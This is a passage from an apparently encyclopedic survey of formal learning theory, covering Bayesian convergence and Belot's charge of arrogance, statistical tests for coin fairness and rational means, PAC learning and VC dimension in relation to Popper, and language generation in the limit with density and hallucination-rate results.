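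Step 3 is possible because Rⱼ is refutable, so each stream chosen from a later piece departs from Rⱼ after finitely many observations. We can make the stream's probability tiny compared with that of the Rⱼ streams that fit the data up to that point. Suppose Rⱼ is the first piece containing the true stream. The data eventually contradict all the earlier pieces, and from then on the true hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/(1 + 1/2ⁿ), which approaches 1.

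This construction also works when there are more than two possible observations. It seems to work for every question the characterization theorem covers, provided we can number the possible observations. However, the encyclopedia's June 2026 revision describes the general case as still open.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

No method can settle whether finitely or infinitely many swans are black if every sequence of colours is possible. But the convergence theorem still applies, so every Bayesian is certain that she will settle the question. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot argues that an account of rationality shouldn't require such arrogance ("orgulity" is an old word for pride).

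For example, suppose a learner thinks there is a 1/2 chance that a fair coin determines the colour of every swan. Otherwise, the coin determines the colours of only the first *N* swans and the rest are white, where *N* is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on. Once she has seen a swan, she gives "finitely many are black" a probability above 1/2 exactly when the latest run of white swans is longer than all the data before it. We can keep changing her mind by showing her a black swan, then just enough white ones to bring that probability back above 1/2, then another black one, and so on.

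| Swans seen | Black swans so far | Latest swan | Probability that finitely many are black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Black | 0.333 |
| 3 | 1 | White | 0.579 |
| 4 | 2 | Black | 0.059 |
| 9 | 2 | White | 0.572 |
| 10 | 3 | Black | 0.001 |
| 21 | 3 | White | 0.571 |

If this continues forever, her probability never settles on either side of 1/2. By the convergence theorem, she assigned probability 0 to the set of streams that would have this effect.

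Kelly and Glymour used a stream like the one above against Bayesians in 1989. Belot adds that such streams are typical, in a topological sense, for a question like this one and an open-minded prior. He calls a prior *open-minded* about a hypothesis if, whatever the data so far, some further data would bring the hypothesis's probability to at least 1/2 and other data would bring it below 1/2.

Lin called a set of worlds negligible if, whatever the data so far, further data could rule out the whole set. A set of streams is *meagre* if it is a countable union of negligible sets, and a property is *typical* if the streams that lack it form a meagre set. Meagre sets can also be characterized by a game in which two players take turns extending a finite sequence, and the first player wins if the resulting infinite sequence belongs to a given set. The second player has a winning strategy exactly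 when the set is meagre.

Suppose two players take turns extending a stream of data. On each turn, the second player can add data that bring an open-minded Bayesian's probability for a hypothesis to at least 1/2, then data that bring it below 1/2. Whatever the first player does, the Bayesian then changes sides forever. The streams on which she succeeds therefore form a meagre set, although she gives that set a probability of 1.

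However, typicality is a poor standard for judging priors. A learner who is certain from the start that infinitely many swans are black is right on a typical stream without learning anything, like the constant rule for the ravens. Zaffora Blando also points out that the streams in which the proportion of ones approaches 1/2 form a meagre set, so anyone who expects a fair coin to land heads about half the time gives a typical set of streams a probability of 0.

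The charge of arrogance doesn't depend on topology. The learner can prove that some streams would defeat her, yet she must be certain that none of them will occur. A Bayesian can reply that a probability of 0 doesn't mean impossibility. A fair coin could land heads forever, and people who give this a probability of 0 don't seem arrogant. Juhl's 1993 paper includes a proof that ideally rational learners need not disregard failures they give a probability of 0. This makes the certainty less objectionable, but it also means a Bayesian can't use the convergence theorem to dismiss those failures.

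### Modest priors and finite inquiries

Adam Elga suggested in 2016 that Bayesians can be modest if they give up *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of a countable union of exclusive hypotheses is the sum of their probabilities. Kelly had already blamed this rule in 1996. Without it, a learner can assign probability 1/2 to "all ones" and 1/2 to "a zero appears at some time", but 0 to the first zero appearing at any particular time. After any number of ones, her probability for "all ones" is still 1/2. She can therefore admit in advance that she may never learn the truth.

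But giving up countable additivity can lead to worse failures than indecision. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the modest priors proposed by Elga, and later by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, allow a learner to become certain of a false hypothesis. For example, suppose a learner gives two theories about swans a probability of 1/2 each. Under the first, every swan has a 10% chance of being black. Under the second, a fair coin determines each swan's colour up to some point, after which all swans are white, and the learner gives each particular point a probability of 0.

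Suppose the second theory is true, so that eventually only white swans appear. Because the learner assigns every particular turning point a probability of 0, she always expects the change to come later. She therefore gives the next swan a 1/2 chance of being white under the second theory and a 9/10 chance under the first. Each white swan is then evidence for the first theory, and she becomes certain that infinitely many swans are black. She could admit this danger from the start, but doing so would hardly justify adopting such a prior.

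Brian Weatherson proposed in 2015 that a modest learner should use a set of priors instead of a single one, but this can also prevent learning. Suppose the set includes every version of the fast learner's prior that gives "all ones" a positive probability, however small. Each prior converges, but after any number of ones, those that started with the lowest probabilities still give "all ones" a probability near 0, so the set never reaches agreement. A smaller set could, but someone would have to justify leaving out the other priors.

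Simon Huttegger argued in 2015 that endless streams of observations are an idealization of long finite ones, and that we shouldn't rely on distinctions that would take infinitely many observations to draw. In the framework he recommends, two hypotheses count as the same if the learner gives probability 0 to one being true and the other false. "I will never settle the question" then counts as the same hypothesis as a contradiction, so she isn't neglecting a real possibility when she gives it probability 0.

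This reply is plausible for the question about infinitely many black swans. The stream that defeats our open-minded learner has only nineteen black swans in its first million, and it's hard to see what a scientist would lose by never knowing whether there will always be another. But under the same framework, "all ones" would also count as a contradiction, so a learner would be excused for giving it a probability of 0, even though a scientist does want to be able to learn that all ravens are black.

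Zaffora Blando asks instead which questions give rise to Belot's problem. Suppose the stream is the binary expansion of an unknown quantity between 0 and 1. After ten bits, the possible values lie in an interval of width 1/1024, so the learner's estimate can't be wrong by more than that. If her prior gives every finite sequence a positive probability, she converges on every stream. She also does so for any question that finitely many observations always settle, such as whether the first hundred patients recovered. For some harder questions she still succeeds on a typical stream, but every sufficiently complex class of questions includes some for which she fails on a typical stream. Belot's objection therefore doesn't apply to ordinary measurement, even with the rules of probability unchanged.

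### Convergence as a test of priors

If some priors converge and others don't, we could use convergence to decide which priors are acceptable. Statisticians have studied this for hypotheses about chances. They call a prior *consistent* at a chance hypothesis if, when that hypothesis is true, there is a chance of 1 that the learner's probability becomes concentrated around it. (This has nothing to do with agreeing with past data, which is what "consistent" meant for computable learners.)

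David Freedman proved in 1963 that, for a process with finitely many outcomes, such as a coin toss, a prior is consistent at a hypothesis exactly when it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that hypothesis. If a learner is certain that a coin has a 1/3 chance of landing heads, her prior is therefore consistent only at 1/3, whereas a prior spread evenly over all the possible chances is consistent at every one of them.

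With infinitely many outcomes, spreading probability everywhere no longer guarantees convergence to the truth. Belot reports another result of Freedman's, that for any two chance hypotheses, some prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first, yet its posterior converges to the second when the first is true. This can happen because a neighbourhood closely restricts the chances of only finitely many outcomes, so the hypotheses in it may fit the others badly. Freedman also proved that typical priors are consistent only on a meagre set of hypotheses, although some are consistent everywhere. In 1986, Persi Diaconis and Freedman showed that even a natural-looking prior can fail in the standard problem of estimating a quantity from measurements whose errors have an unknown distribution. So a learner can't assume that an apparently unbiased prior will lead to the truth.

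In *Objectively reliable subjective probabilities* (1997), Juhl proposed as a general rule that where some method would succeed, we should use a prior that also succeeds, if one exists. This rule excludes any prior that gives "all ones" a probability of 0, but it does not require a single correct prior. It gives less guidance about how probable "all ones" should be, since any positive probability will do.

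Lin wants standards of convergence to restrict priors even in the hard raven problem, where a nonblack raven may stay hidden forever. Suppose a learner assigns probability 0.09 to "all ravens are black" and 0.01 to "a nonblack raven exists but will never appear", and spreads the remaining 0.90 over the possible times at which a nonblack raven first appears. As she sees more black ravens and no others, her probability that all ravens are black approaches 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9. If she had reversed the first two numbers, it would approach 0.1. The evidence never changes the ratio between the probabilities of these two hypotheses, so only a restriction on priors can favour the first.

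If we require her probability to approach 1 when all ravens are black, she must give the hidden raven a probability of 0. She would then be certain, before seeing any ravens, about something that no observation could test. If we require only that her probability eventually stay above 1/2, she just has to consider the hidden raven less likely to exist than not. This seems more reasonable, but it leaves her far from certain that all ravens are black.

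### Whether evidence permits more than one response

*Permissivists* hold that people with the same evidence can rationally have different degrees of belief. Sophie Horowitz has objected that they can't explain why rational beliefs are more accurate than irrational ones. Suppose the rational probabilities for some hypothesis run from 0.6 to 0.9, and yours is 0.9. By standard measures of accuracy, you should expect 0.95, which is irrational, to be more accurate than 0.6, which is rational, because 0.95 is closer to your own probability.

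In *Permissivism, the Value of Rationality, and a Convergence-Theoretic Epistemology*, Ye argues that rational beliefs are valuable because they converge better as evidence grows. Different priors can converge equally well, and some problems force a choice between fast convergence and few changes of mind. If no way of making that choice is best, more than one response is rational. Learners with different opinions can agree about how well a prior converges, because they can work it out by mathematics alone.

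Ye illustrates this with a "counterinductivist" whose probability that all ravens are black is 1/3 − 1/(*n* + 4) after *n* black ravens, which never reaches 1/3. But a countably additive prior allows this only if it assigns some probability to there being a nonblack raven that never appears. Otherwise, if "all ravens are black" starts with a positive probability, that probability must approach 1 as the run of black ravens continues. A countably additive learner who gives the hypothesis a probability of 0 would illustrate Ye's point better.

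This approach supports permissivism, but it may permit too much. The fast and slow learners both converge on every possible stream. Ye counts one prior as faster than another only if it never takes longer to come within any given margin of the truth, on any stream, and sometimes takes less time. The fast learner does better if all the ravens are black, but if the first nonblack raven is the fiftieth, the slow learner does better because her probability for "all ravens are black" never rises as high. So neither prior is faster by this definition. Yet after a hundred black ravens, the slow learner gives "all ravens are black" a probability of 0.505, while the fast learner gives it more than 0.999. Ye suggests combining convergence with standards of short-run accuracy, and someone who has to bet on the next hundred ravens would need such a standard to choose between the two priors.

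## Other standards of success: chance data, error bounds and generation, 1973 to 2026

The hypothesis "this coin is fair" is consistent with every finite run of tosses, whereas a single white raven refutes "all ravens are black". A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, though this is extremely unlikely. Every hypothesis that gives heads a chance strictly between 0 and 1 allows the same data streams, so no method can tell these hypotheses apart on every possible stream.

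Success with such hypotheses therefore needs a new definition. Computer scientists have also changed the definition to set a deadline or to require something less than finding the true hypothesis.

### Testing whether a coin is fair

Statisticians call a method *consistent* if, whichever hypothesis is true, its probability of returning the true answer tends to 1 as the sample grows. If P gives the true chances and H(P) is the hypothesis that is correct for P, this means that

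lim P(M(ε|n) = H(P)) = 1

as *n* goes to infinity, for every P that the background assumptions allow. The usual assumptions are that the observations are independent and that the chances stay the same from one observation to the next.

Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, used a test that we can adapt to a coin. After *n* tosses, the method answers "biased" if the proportion of heads differs from 1/2 by at least

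t(*n*) = √(ln(π²*n*²/3α) / 2*n*),

and otherwise answers "fair". The number α limits one kind of error, and we set it at 0.05. After 100 tosses t(*n*) is 0.259, so the method answers "biased" if there are at least 76 heads or at most 24. After 10,000 tosses t(*n*) is only 0.034, and 5,337 heads are enough.

| Chance of heads | True answer | Probability of the true answer after 100 tosses | After 10,000 tosses |
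|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fair | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 |
| 51% | Biased | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| 60% | Biased | Below 0.001 | Above 0.999 |

If the coin is fair, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a wrong answer after *n* tosses to 6α/(π²*n*²). These limits add up to α over all *n*, so the chance that the method ever classifies a fair coin as biased is at most 5%. If the coin is biased, the proportion of heads approaches the true chance while t(*n*) shrinks to 0. In both cases, the method settles on the correct answer with probability 1.

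A million tosses would be enough to detect the bias of the 51% coin, but no fixed number is enough for every biased coin. Suppose a test has a 90% chance of returning "fair" after 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. If a second coin's chance of heads differs from one half by one in a billion, the chance of that result changes by at most 10,000 billionths, so the test is still almost 90% likely to wrongly return "fair".

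Genin and Kelly call a hypothesis statistically verifiable if, for every α > 0, some method accepts it with probability at most α when it is false and with a probability that tends to 1 as the sample grows when it is true. A hypothesis is statistically refutable if its negation is verifiable. "This coin is fair" is refutable but not verifiable, like "all ravens are black".

They then proved a version of the characterization theorem using a topology in which two chance hypotheses are close if they assign similar probabilities to the same observable events. For coins, this is the ordinary topology on the numbers from 0 to 1. The statistically verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets. A question with countably many answers has a consistent method if and only if each answer is a countable union of statistically refutable hypotheses.

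The theorem partly answers Reichenbach's objection that experimental results are only probable, because the inquirer can reach the truth even though no result contradicts any hypothesis. But she has to know how chance affects the data. If the coin wears down as she tosses it, the guarantee no longer applies.

### When more data make the truth less likely

A consistent method's probability of giving the true answer can fall for a while before it approaches 1. Suppose a scientist answers "biased" only if a fair coin would give a result at least that lopsided 5% of the time or less. The table shows how often she is right when the coin lands heads 80% of the time.

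| Tosses | Results she counts as biased | Probability that she answers "biased" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | All the same | 0.262 |
| 7 | All the same | 0.210 |
| 8 | All the same | 0.168 |
| 9 | At most one exception | 0.436 |

With eight tosses she can't yet allow an exception, because a fair coin gives at most one exception 7% of the time. So two extra tosses reduce her chance of finding the truth from 26% to 17%.

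In a 2018 dissertation, Genin treated such a fall as the statistical counterpart of dropping a truth for a falsehood. In general, no method can avoid every small fall, so Genin required that the chance of a true answer never fall by more than a chosen amount α as the sample grows. The test in the table fails this requirement for α = 0.05, since its chance of a true answer falls by 0.094. Genin proved that for a wide range of problems, including this one, some consistent method meets the requirement, however small α is.

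The requirement also gives a reason to favour the simpler hypothesis. Suppose a consistent method has more than an α chance of calling a fair coin biased after *n* tosses. It then also has more than an α chance of correctly calling a very slightly biased coin biased. But after some larger number of tosses, the method will almost certainly call the fair coin fair, and the biased coin too if its bias is small enough. Its chance of being right about the biased coin has then fallen by more than α. So a consistent method that meets the requirement must have at most an α chance of calling a fair coin biased.

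This partly answers Carnap's complaint that convergence doesn't restrict the short run. But it still allows delay, because a method can answer "fair" for the first million tosses without any false alarms.

### Cover's test for a rational mean

No method is consistent at every possible chance for the question of whether a coin's chance of heads is rational, meaning a fraction of whole numbers. This is because "irrational" is not a countable union of refutable hypotheses, by a standard theorem of topology, although "rational" is one, with a hypothesis for each fraction.

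In 1973 the American information theorist Thomas Cover found a test that almost succeeds. It applies to the mean of any repeated, independent measurement with a finite variance. For a coin, the mean is the chance of heads. We list the fractions from 0 to 1 as 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. Leshem (2026), in *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, describes the test in a form that allows the following choices:

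1. Make decision number *j* after *n* = *j*⁵ observations, and keep that answer until the next decision.
2. Calculate the average of the observations so far and their standard deviation *s*.
3. Form an interval that extends 1.1 × *s* × √(2 ln ln *n* / *n*) on each side of the average. (If the observations are all equal, use a tiny positive width instead.)
4. Find the first fraction on the list that lies in the interval.
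5. If it is one of the first *j* fractions on the list, return it. Otherwise, answer "irrational".

The table compares a coin whose chance of heads is 1/3 with one whose chance is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. For simplicity, the observed average equals the true chance throughout.

| Decision | Tosses | Chance 1/3: first fraction found | Answer | Chance 1/√2: first fraction found | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
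| 3 | 243 | 1/3 (4th on the list) | Irrational | 2/3 (5th) | Irrational |
| 4 | 1,024 | 1/3 (4th) | 1/3 | 5/7 (18th) | Irrational |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1/3 (4th) | 1/3 | 12/17 (93rd) | Irrational |

The width of the interval comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far averages stray from the true mean. With probability 1, the interval contains the true mean from some point on. If the mean is a fraction, the shrinking interval eventually excludes every fraction listed before it, and *j* eventually reaches its position on the list. From then on, the test returns the right fraction.

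If the mean is irrational, the test can go wrong only if, for infinitely many *j*, the mean lies within a small distance δ of one of the first *j* fractions. For each *j*, the numbers that close to those fractions have a total length of at most 2*j*δ. The decisions are far enough apart that these lengths have a finite sum over all *j*, so the numbers that fall within δ infinitely often have a total length of zero. For every other irrational mean, the test settles on "irrational" with probability 1.

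For a coin, the exceptional set has length zero but is large in the topological sense that Belot used against Bayesians. For each *k*, take the coins on which the test has at least a 1/2 chance of answering "irrational" at every decision from the *k*th on. Their chances of heads form a closed set that contains no fraction, and so contains no interval. The union of these sets is therefore meagre, and it includes every irrational chance on which the test succeeds, so the test fails for a typical irrational chance. We can ignore the exceptions if we treat the true mean as a random point on a line, but nobody has shown that the constants of nature are distributed that way.

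Cover's result addresses the objection that requiring convergence on every possible stream is too strict. No method can settle the question completely, but one can succeed if we allow it to fail on a set of length zero. The result also applies more widely, because the list can contain any countable set of numbers, such as the values that competing theories predict for a physical constant.

### What a program can learn about a rational mean

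Leshem asked which sets of fractions a program can test for. Given a set A, the program must output after each observation whether the mean belongs to A. Whenever the mean is rational, the program must, with probability 1, make only finitely many errors. Leshem proved that this is possible if and only if a program can decide in the limit, given a number *i*, whether the *i*th fraction on the list belongs to A. The testable sets therefore correspond exactly to the limit-computable sets of 1965.

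In one direction, the program combines Cover's test, which eventually settles on the position *i* of the true mean, with a second procedure that gives its current answer about whether fraction *i* is in A. Once both have settled, the program's answer stays correct.

In the other direction, suppose a test succeeds. We can then decide in the limit whether a fraction *q* is in A by giving the test the data *q*, *q*, *q* and so on, and following its answers. This source is permitted because a measurement may have no random variation. The same result holds for coin tosses. If *q* is the chance of heads, a program can calculate the exact probability that the test answers "yes" after *n* tosses, and this probability tends to 1 if *q* is in A and to 0 if it isn't.

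For example, a program can test whether the mean is a fraction whose position in a list of fractions is the number of a program that halts. It can't test whether the position is the number of a program that halts on *every* input, because no program can decide, even in the limit, which programs do.

Leshem reads the theorem as a precise version of Popper's picture of science. For the sets it covers, a computable method that makes and revises conjectures will "eventually cease to be falsified". For the others, endless revision isn't enough, which Leshem calls a limit on Popperian optimism.

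The comparison with Popper needs some qualification, because the theorem adds a guarantee that he never offered. Also, no observation can strictly falsify a hypothesis about a coin's chance of heads, unless that chance is 0 or 1. Popper recognized this problem and proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out. Cover's intervals make such an agreement exact, and they shrink slowly enough that the errors eventually stop. The untestable sets that limit optimism depend on an arbitrary numbering of fractions and programs, so they give little reason to think that any question in physics is untestable.

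### Probably approximately correct learning

In "A Theory of the Learnable" (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a standard with a deadline, which now has the name *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. A source supplies cases at random, each independent of the others, and an unknown rule from a known class labels each case "yes" or "no". After *m* labelled cases, the learner returns a rule. The *error* of this rule is the probability that it mislabels a new case from the same source. A learner succeeds if:

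**For every ε > 0 and δ > 0, there is a number *m* such that, for every source and every rule in the class, the error after *m* cases is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.**

"Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. Because *m* is chosen before the source and the rule, one sample size has to be enough for every source and every rule, as in uniform convergence.

Suppose a kind of seed germinates exactly when the temperature reaches some unknown threshold. A botanist tries 90 seeds at temperatures drawn from any random source, and conjectures that the threshold is the lowest temperature at which a seed germinated. Consider the band just above the true threshold that contains 5% of the temperatures from the source. If any trial falls in this band, the botanist's rule can be wrong only inside the band, so its error is at most 5%. The chance that all 90 trials miss the band is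 0.95⁹⁰, or less than 1%. So 90 trials are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, wherever the threshold is.

A similar calculation works for any finite class of rules. A rule with an error above ε agrees with *m* random cases with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, so with *N* rules, ln(*N*/δ)/ε cases are enough. For the same ε and δ, 231 cases are enough for a thousand rules and 369 for a million.

For infinite classes, the sample size depends on the *VC dimension*, which the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970. This is the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For temperature thresholds it is 1. Some threshold labels a given temperature "yes" and another labels it "no", but no threshold gives "yes" at 10 degrees and "no" at 20. In 1989 Anselm Blumer and three colleagues proved that, apart from some technical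 conditions, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. (Valiant also required the learner to run in a reasonable time, which can be impossible even for a class with a low VC dimension.)

If a class of rules has infinite VC dimension, no fixed sample size guarantees a low error for every rule in it. One example is the class of rules that each answer "yes" only for the members of some finite set of whole numbers. These rules can label any thousand numbers in every possible way. If the source draws each case at random from a thousand numbers and the learner sees 500 cases, at least half the numbers remain unseen, and their labels could be anything. For some rule in the class, the learner's error will then average at least 25%. The same argument works for a larger sample if we use twice as many numbers as cases.

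Like Gold's finite languages, this class is identifiable in the limit from complete data. So neither standard implies the other:

| Class of rules | Exact identification in the limit from complete data | PAC learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds at whole numbers of degrees | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds at any real number | No | Yes |
| Finite sets of whole numbers | Yes | No |

The second row has uncountably many possible answers, too many for any method to settle. A PAC learner doesn't need the exact threshold.

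The PAC standard changes both the ornithologist's answer and her assumptions. If more than 5% of the ravens from a source are nonblack, the chance that 90 in a row are all black is below 1%. So a rule of inferring "at least 95% are black" from 90 black ravens will seldom mislead her. But she doesn't learn that all ravens are black, and the result applies only to ravens from the same source.

This resolves the complaint about deadlines and partly resolves Putnam's complaint that people need a reason to rely on a theory in the next case. But that reason depends on assuming that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Hume asked what could justify that assumption, and the theorem does not provide a justification.

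### Does VC dimension measure Popper's falsifiability?

Vapnik and several philosophers have connected VC dimension with Popper's idea of falsifiability. If a class of rules has VC dimension *d*, any *d* + 1 cases can be labelled in a way that contradicts every rule in the class. If the VC dimension is infinite, there are arbitrarily large samples for which every possible labelling fits some rule in the class. Popper made a similar complaint about psychologists, who he said could interpret any human behaviour as support for their theories. Dale's strict requirement for hypotheses about swans also amounts to a finite VC dimension.

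Balduzzi (2014), in *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable*, thinks that VC dimension reflects falsifiability only indirectly, and proposes measures that count excluded possibilities. Balduzzi uses "theory" for a class of rules. There are 2ⁿ ways to label *n* cases, and if the theory's rules can produce *N* of them, one of Balduzzi's measures of falsifiability is

G = 1 − (log₂ *N*)/*n*.

Thresholds can label 100 temperatures in only 101 ways, so G is 0.93. For 10,000 temperatures it is 0.9987. Balduzzi calls a theory falsifiable if G approaches 1 as *n* grows, and proves that a learner can eventually predict about as well as the best rule of such a theory. The learner's expected error exceeds that of the best rule by at most √(8(1 − G)), which is about 0.10 for 10,000 temperatures.

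The comparison is with the best rule in the theory, which may still be bad. A theory with only one rule has a G of 1 and a VC dimension of 0, even if that rule is always wrong. Balduzzi points this out and acknowledges that the definition doesn't exactly match what Popper had in mind.

The main difference is that Popper's criterion applies to a single hypothesis, while VC dimension applies to the whole class of hypotheses a scientist is prepared to conjecture. Each rule about a finite set of numbers is falsifiable, since one conflicting label refutes it, but the class of all such rules has infinite VC dimension. Popper would not object to a scientist who proposed these rules one after another and dropped each when it failed. The PAC standard excludes her, even though each of her hypotheses can be tested, because no sample size fixed in advance guarantees that she will probably have an approximately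 correct rule.

So a low VC dimension captures Popper's concern that a scientist shouldn't be able to accommodate every result, but not his preference for bold hypotheses, since a class containing only one rule has dimension 0 however bold that rule is. The learning theorems also support a conclusion Popper rejected, that if a falsifiable theory has done well on past cases and future cases come from the same source, we have reason to expect it to keep doing well. Balduzzi describes this as quantifiable confirmation.

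### Producing correct examples

Another way to relax the standard is to require the learner to generate strings from a language instead of identifying the language. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan study a learner that receives positive data from an unknown infinite language, as in Gold's model. After each string, the learner must produce one of its own, and it gets no feedback on whether that string is correct. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the language and hasn't yet appeared in the data.

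For example, let Mₙ be the set that contains the numbers from 1 to *n* and all the powers of ten. The learner knows that the language is either one of these sets or the set **N** of all positive whole numbers. By Gold's argument, no method can identify the language, because any finite data from **N** also fit some Mₙ. But a learner can always produce a new member of the language by choosing the next power of ten that hasn't appeared, because all the possible languages contain every power of ten.

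Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some learner succeeds for every countable collection of infinite languages. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that learning by enumeration isn't enough, because a learner that uses the first language that fits the data may get stuck on one that is too broad.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit*, give a short proof. We number the languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, without repeats, and choose a finite set of strings from each language as its *witness*. For every earlier language that doesn't contain all of Lᵢ, the witness for Lᵢ includes a string of Lᵢ that the earlier language lacks. We then add strings from Lᵢ until the witness has at least *i* of them. A language is *active* if its whole witness has appeared and it contains all the data. At each stage the learner does the following:

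1. Find the active languages. There are only finitely many, because Lᵢ can't be active until at least *i* different strings have appeared.
2. Choose the active language with the highest number.
3. Produce a string from it that hasn't appeared. (If no language is active, produce any string.)

The chosen language is contained in every other active language. If it weren't, its witness would include a string that some earlier active language lacks. That string has already appeared, so the earlier language wouldn't fit the data and couldn't be active. The true language eventually becomes active and stays active. From then on, the learner chooses either the true language or one contained in it, so every string it produces is correct.

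An Angluin tell-tale has to rule out every narrower language in the class, but a witness has to rule out languages only from the finitely many earlier on the list, so a witness always exists. The learner may keep moving to narrower and narrower languages, which would prevent it from identifying the true one, but the strings it produces would still be correct.

For a finite collection, the learner can even stop making errors after a fixed number of different strings. Some groups of languages in the collection may share only finitely many strings, and we can choose a number *t* larger than any of these totals. After *t* different strings, the languages that fit the data share at least *t* strings, so they must share infinitely many. The learner can produce these shared strings forever without an error. No fixed number of strings guarantees identification, even when the only two candidates are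 the language of all strings and the language of all strings of even length.

For some uncountable collections, no learner succeeds. Li and colleagues use a diagonal argument to prove this for the collection of all infinite sets of numbers. At each step we present a new number and see what the learner produces. If the learner's number hasn't appeared in the data, we never present it. The numbers we present form an infinite set, and the learner never produces a correct new member of it. Li and colleagues also found the exact condition for a learner to succeed on a collection, countable or not. It must be possible to choose finite witnesses so that, at every stage, the active languages have infinitely many strings in common.

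Generation addresses the complaint that scientists often don't need the exact truth. A chemist who wants more reactions that will work doesn't need a complete theory of which reactions are possible. But under this standard she doesn't learn when she can start trusting the suggestions, unless the collection of candidate theories is finite. The model also leaves out the negative data she gets when she tries a suggested reaction and it fails.

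### How much of the language a learner can cover

The learner that produces only powers of ten never makes a mistake, but it misses almost all of the language if the language is **N**. In *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) compare it to a generator of English that produces only sentences such as "this generator is good" and "this generator is very good". Kleinberg and Mullainathan liken a learner's early errors to hallucination, in which a large language model produces false or invalid output, and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a model's output loses variety. They also argue that generation doesn't fundamentally depend on statistical regularities in the data. The theorem supports this for eventual success, but it puts no limit on how long success takes for infinite collections, so it doesn't explain how a real model does well after a finite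 amount of training.

In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei made breadth exact. Put the strings of the true language in a fixed order, and let D be the correct strings that the learner produces before they appear in the data. The *lower density* is

lim inf |D ∩ K[*n*]| / *n*,

where K[*n*] is the set of the first *n* strings of the language. Roughly, it is the largest fraction that the learner is sure to cover in all long enough beginnings of the language.

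We can improve the learner for **N** and the sets Mₙ. Whenever a new number that isn't a power of ten appears in the data, the improved learner produces the smallest number that has not yet appeared in the data or its own output. Otherwise, it produces an unseen power of ten as before. If the language is some Mₙ, only finitely many numbers that aren't powers of ten can appear, so the learner makes only finitely many errors. If the language is **N**, such numbers keep appearing, and the learner fills in the smallest unused number each time, so it produces about half of the numbers up to any large bound.

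No deterministic learner can guarantee more than half of the language, even if it knows the language, because the next item of data may always be the smallest number that hasn't yet appeared in the data or the learner's output. Kleinberg and Wei first proved that a learner can guarantee 1/8 for every countable collection, and then, in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), raised this to the optimal 1/2. Cai and colleagues found a simpler method with the same guarantee. They also proved that a randomized learner can cover 1 − 1/e of the language, or about 63%, if the order of the data doesn't depend on the learner's output.

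These guarantees concern the beginning of the language, so a learner can still leave long gaps later. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) studies the fraction covered in every sufficiently long stretch, wherever it starts. The best possible guarantee for this fraction depends on the collection and the language, and can be any number from 0 to 1/2.

Limiting the learner's memory also reduces breadth. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that remember only the latest string and return an infinite set of strings each time. If no string appears infinitely often in the data, such learners can succeed for every countable collection, but in general they can't guarantee any positive density. For a collection of five languages, the most they can guarantee is that their sets will repeatedly cover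 1/6 of the true language. Remembering the last million strings wouldn't improve this, because they might all be uninformative. Letting the learner choose one string to remember raises the guarantee to at least 1/3.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, instead let a learner make errors forever, as long as the fraction of errors stays within a set bound in the long run. Podnieks's method for predicting bits meets a standard of this kind. Panigrahi and colleagues proved that even a bound of zero makes some new uncountable collections learnable, and that each higher bound adds more.

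Generation is also easier than identification when the data are random. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, report earlier results on samples from a source that produces exactly the strings of some language in the collection. For every countable collection, there is a learner whose probability of producing a wrong string falls exponentially as the sample grows. The rate may depend on the source, so this isn't a PAC guarantee. Identification from such samples requires Angluin's condition.

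Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju then drop the assumption that the source matches a language in the collection. A learner can still look for the language most likely to contain the next string. If some language in the collection is best in this sense, the learner's expected shortfall from it shrinks almost exponentially. If the languages approach a best value that none of them reaches, progress can be arbitrarily slow. Generation does worse. For any learner, there is a source on which it fails at least 99% of the time at infinitely many sample sizes. For a finite collection, generation can succeed if the source can produce every string of at least one of the languages, even if it also produces infinitely many strings outside all of them.
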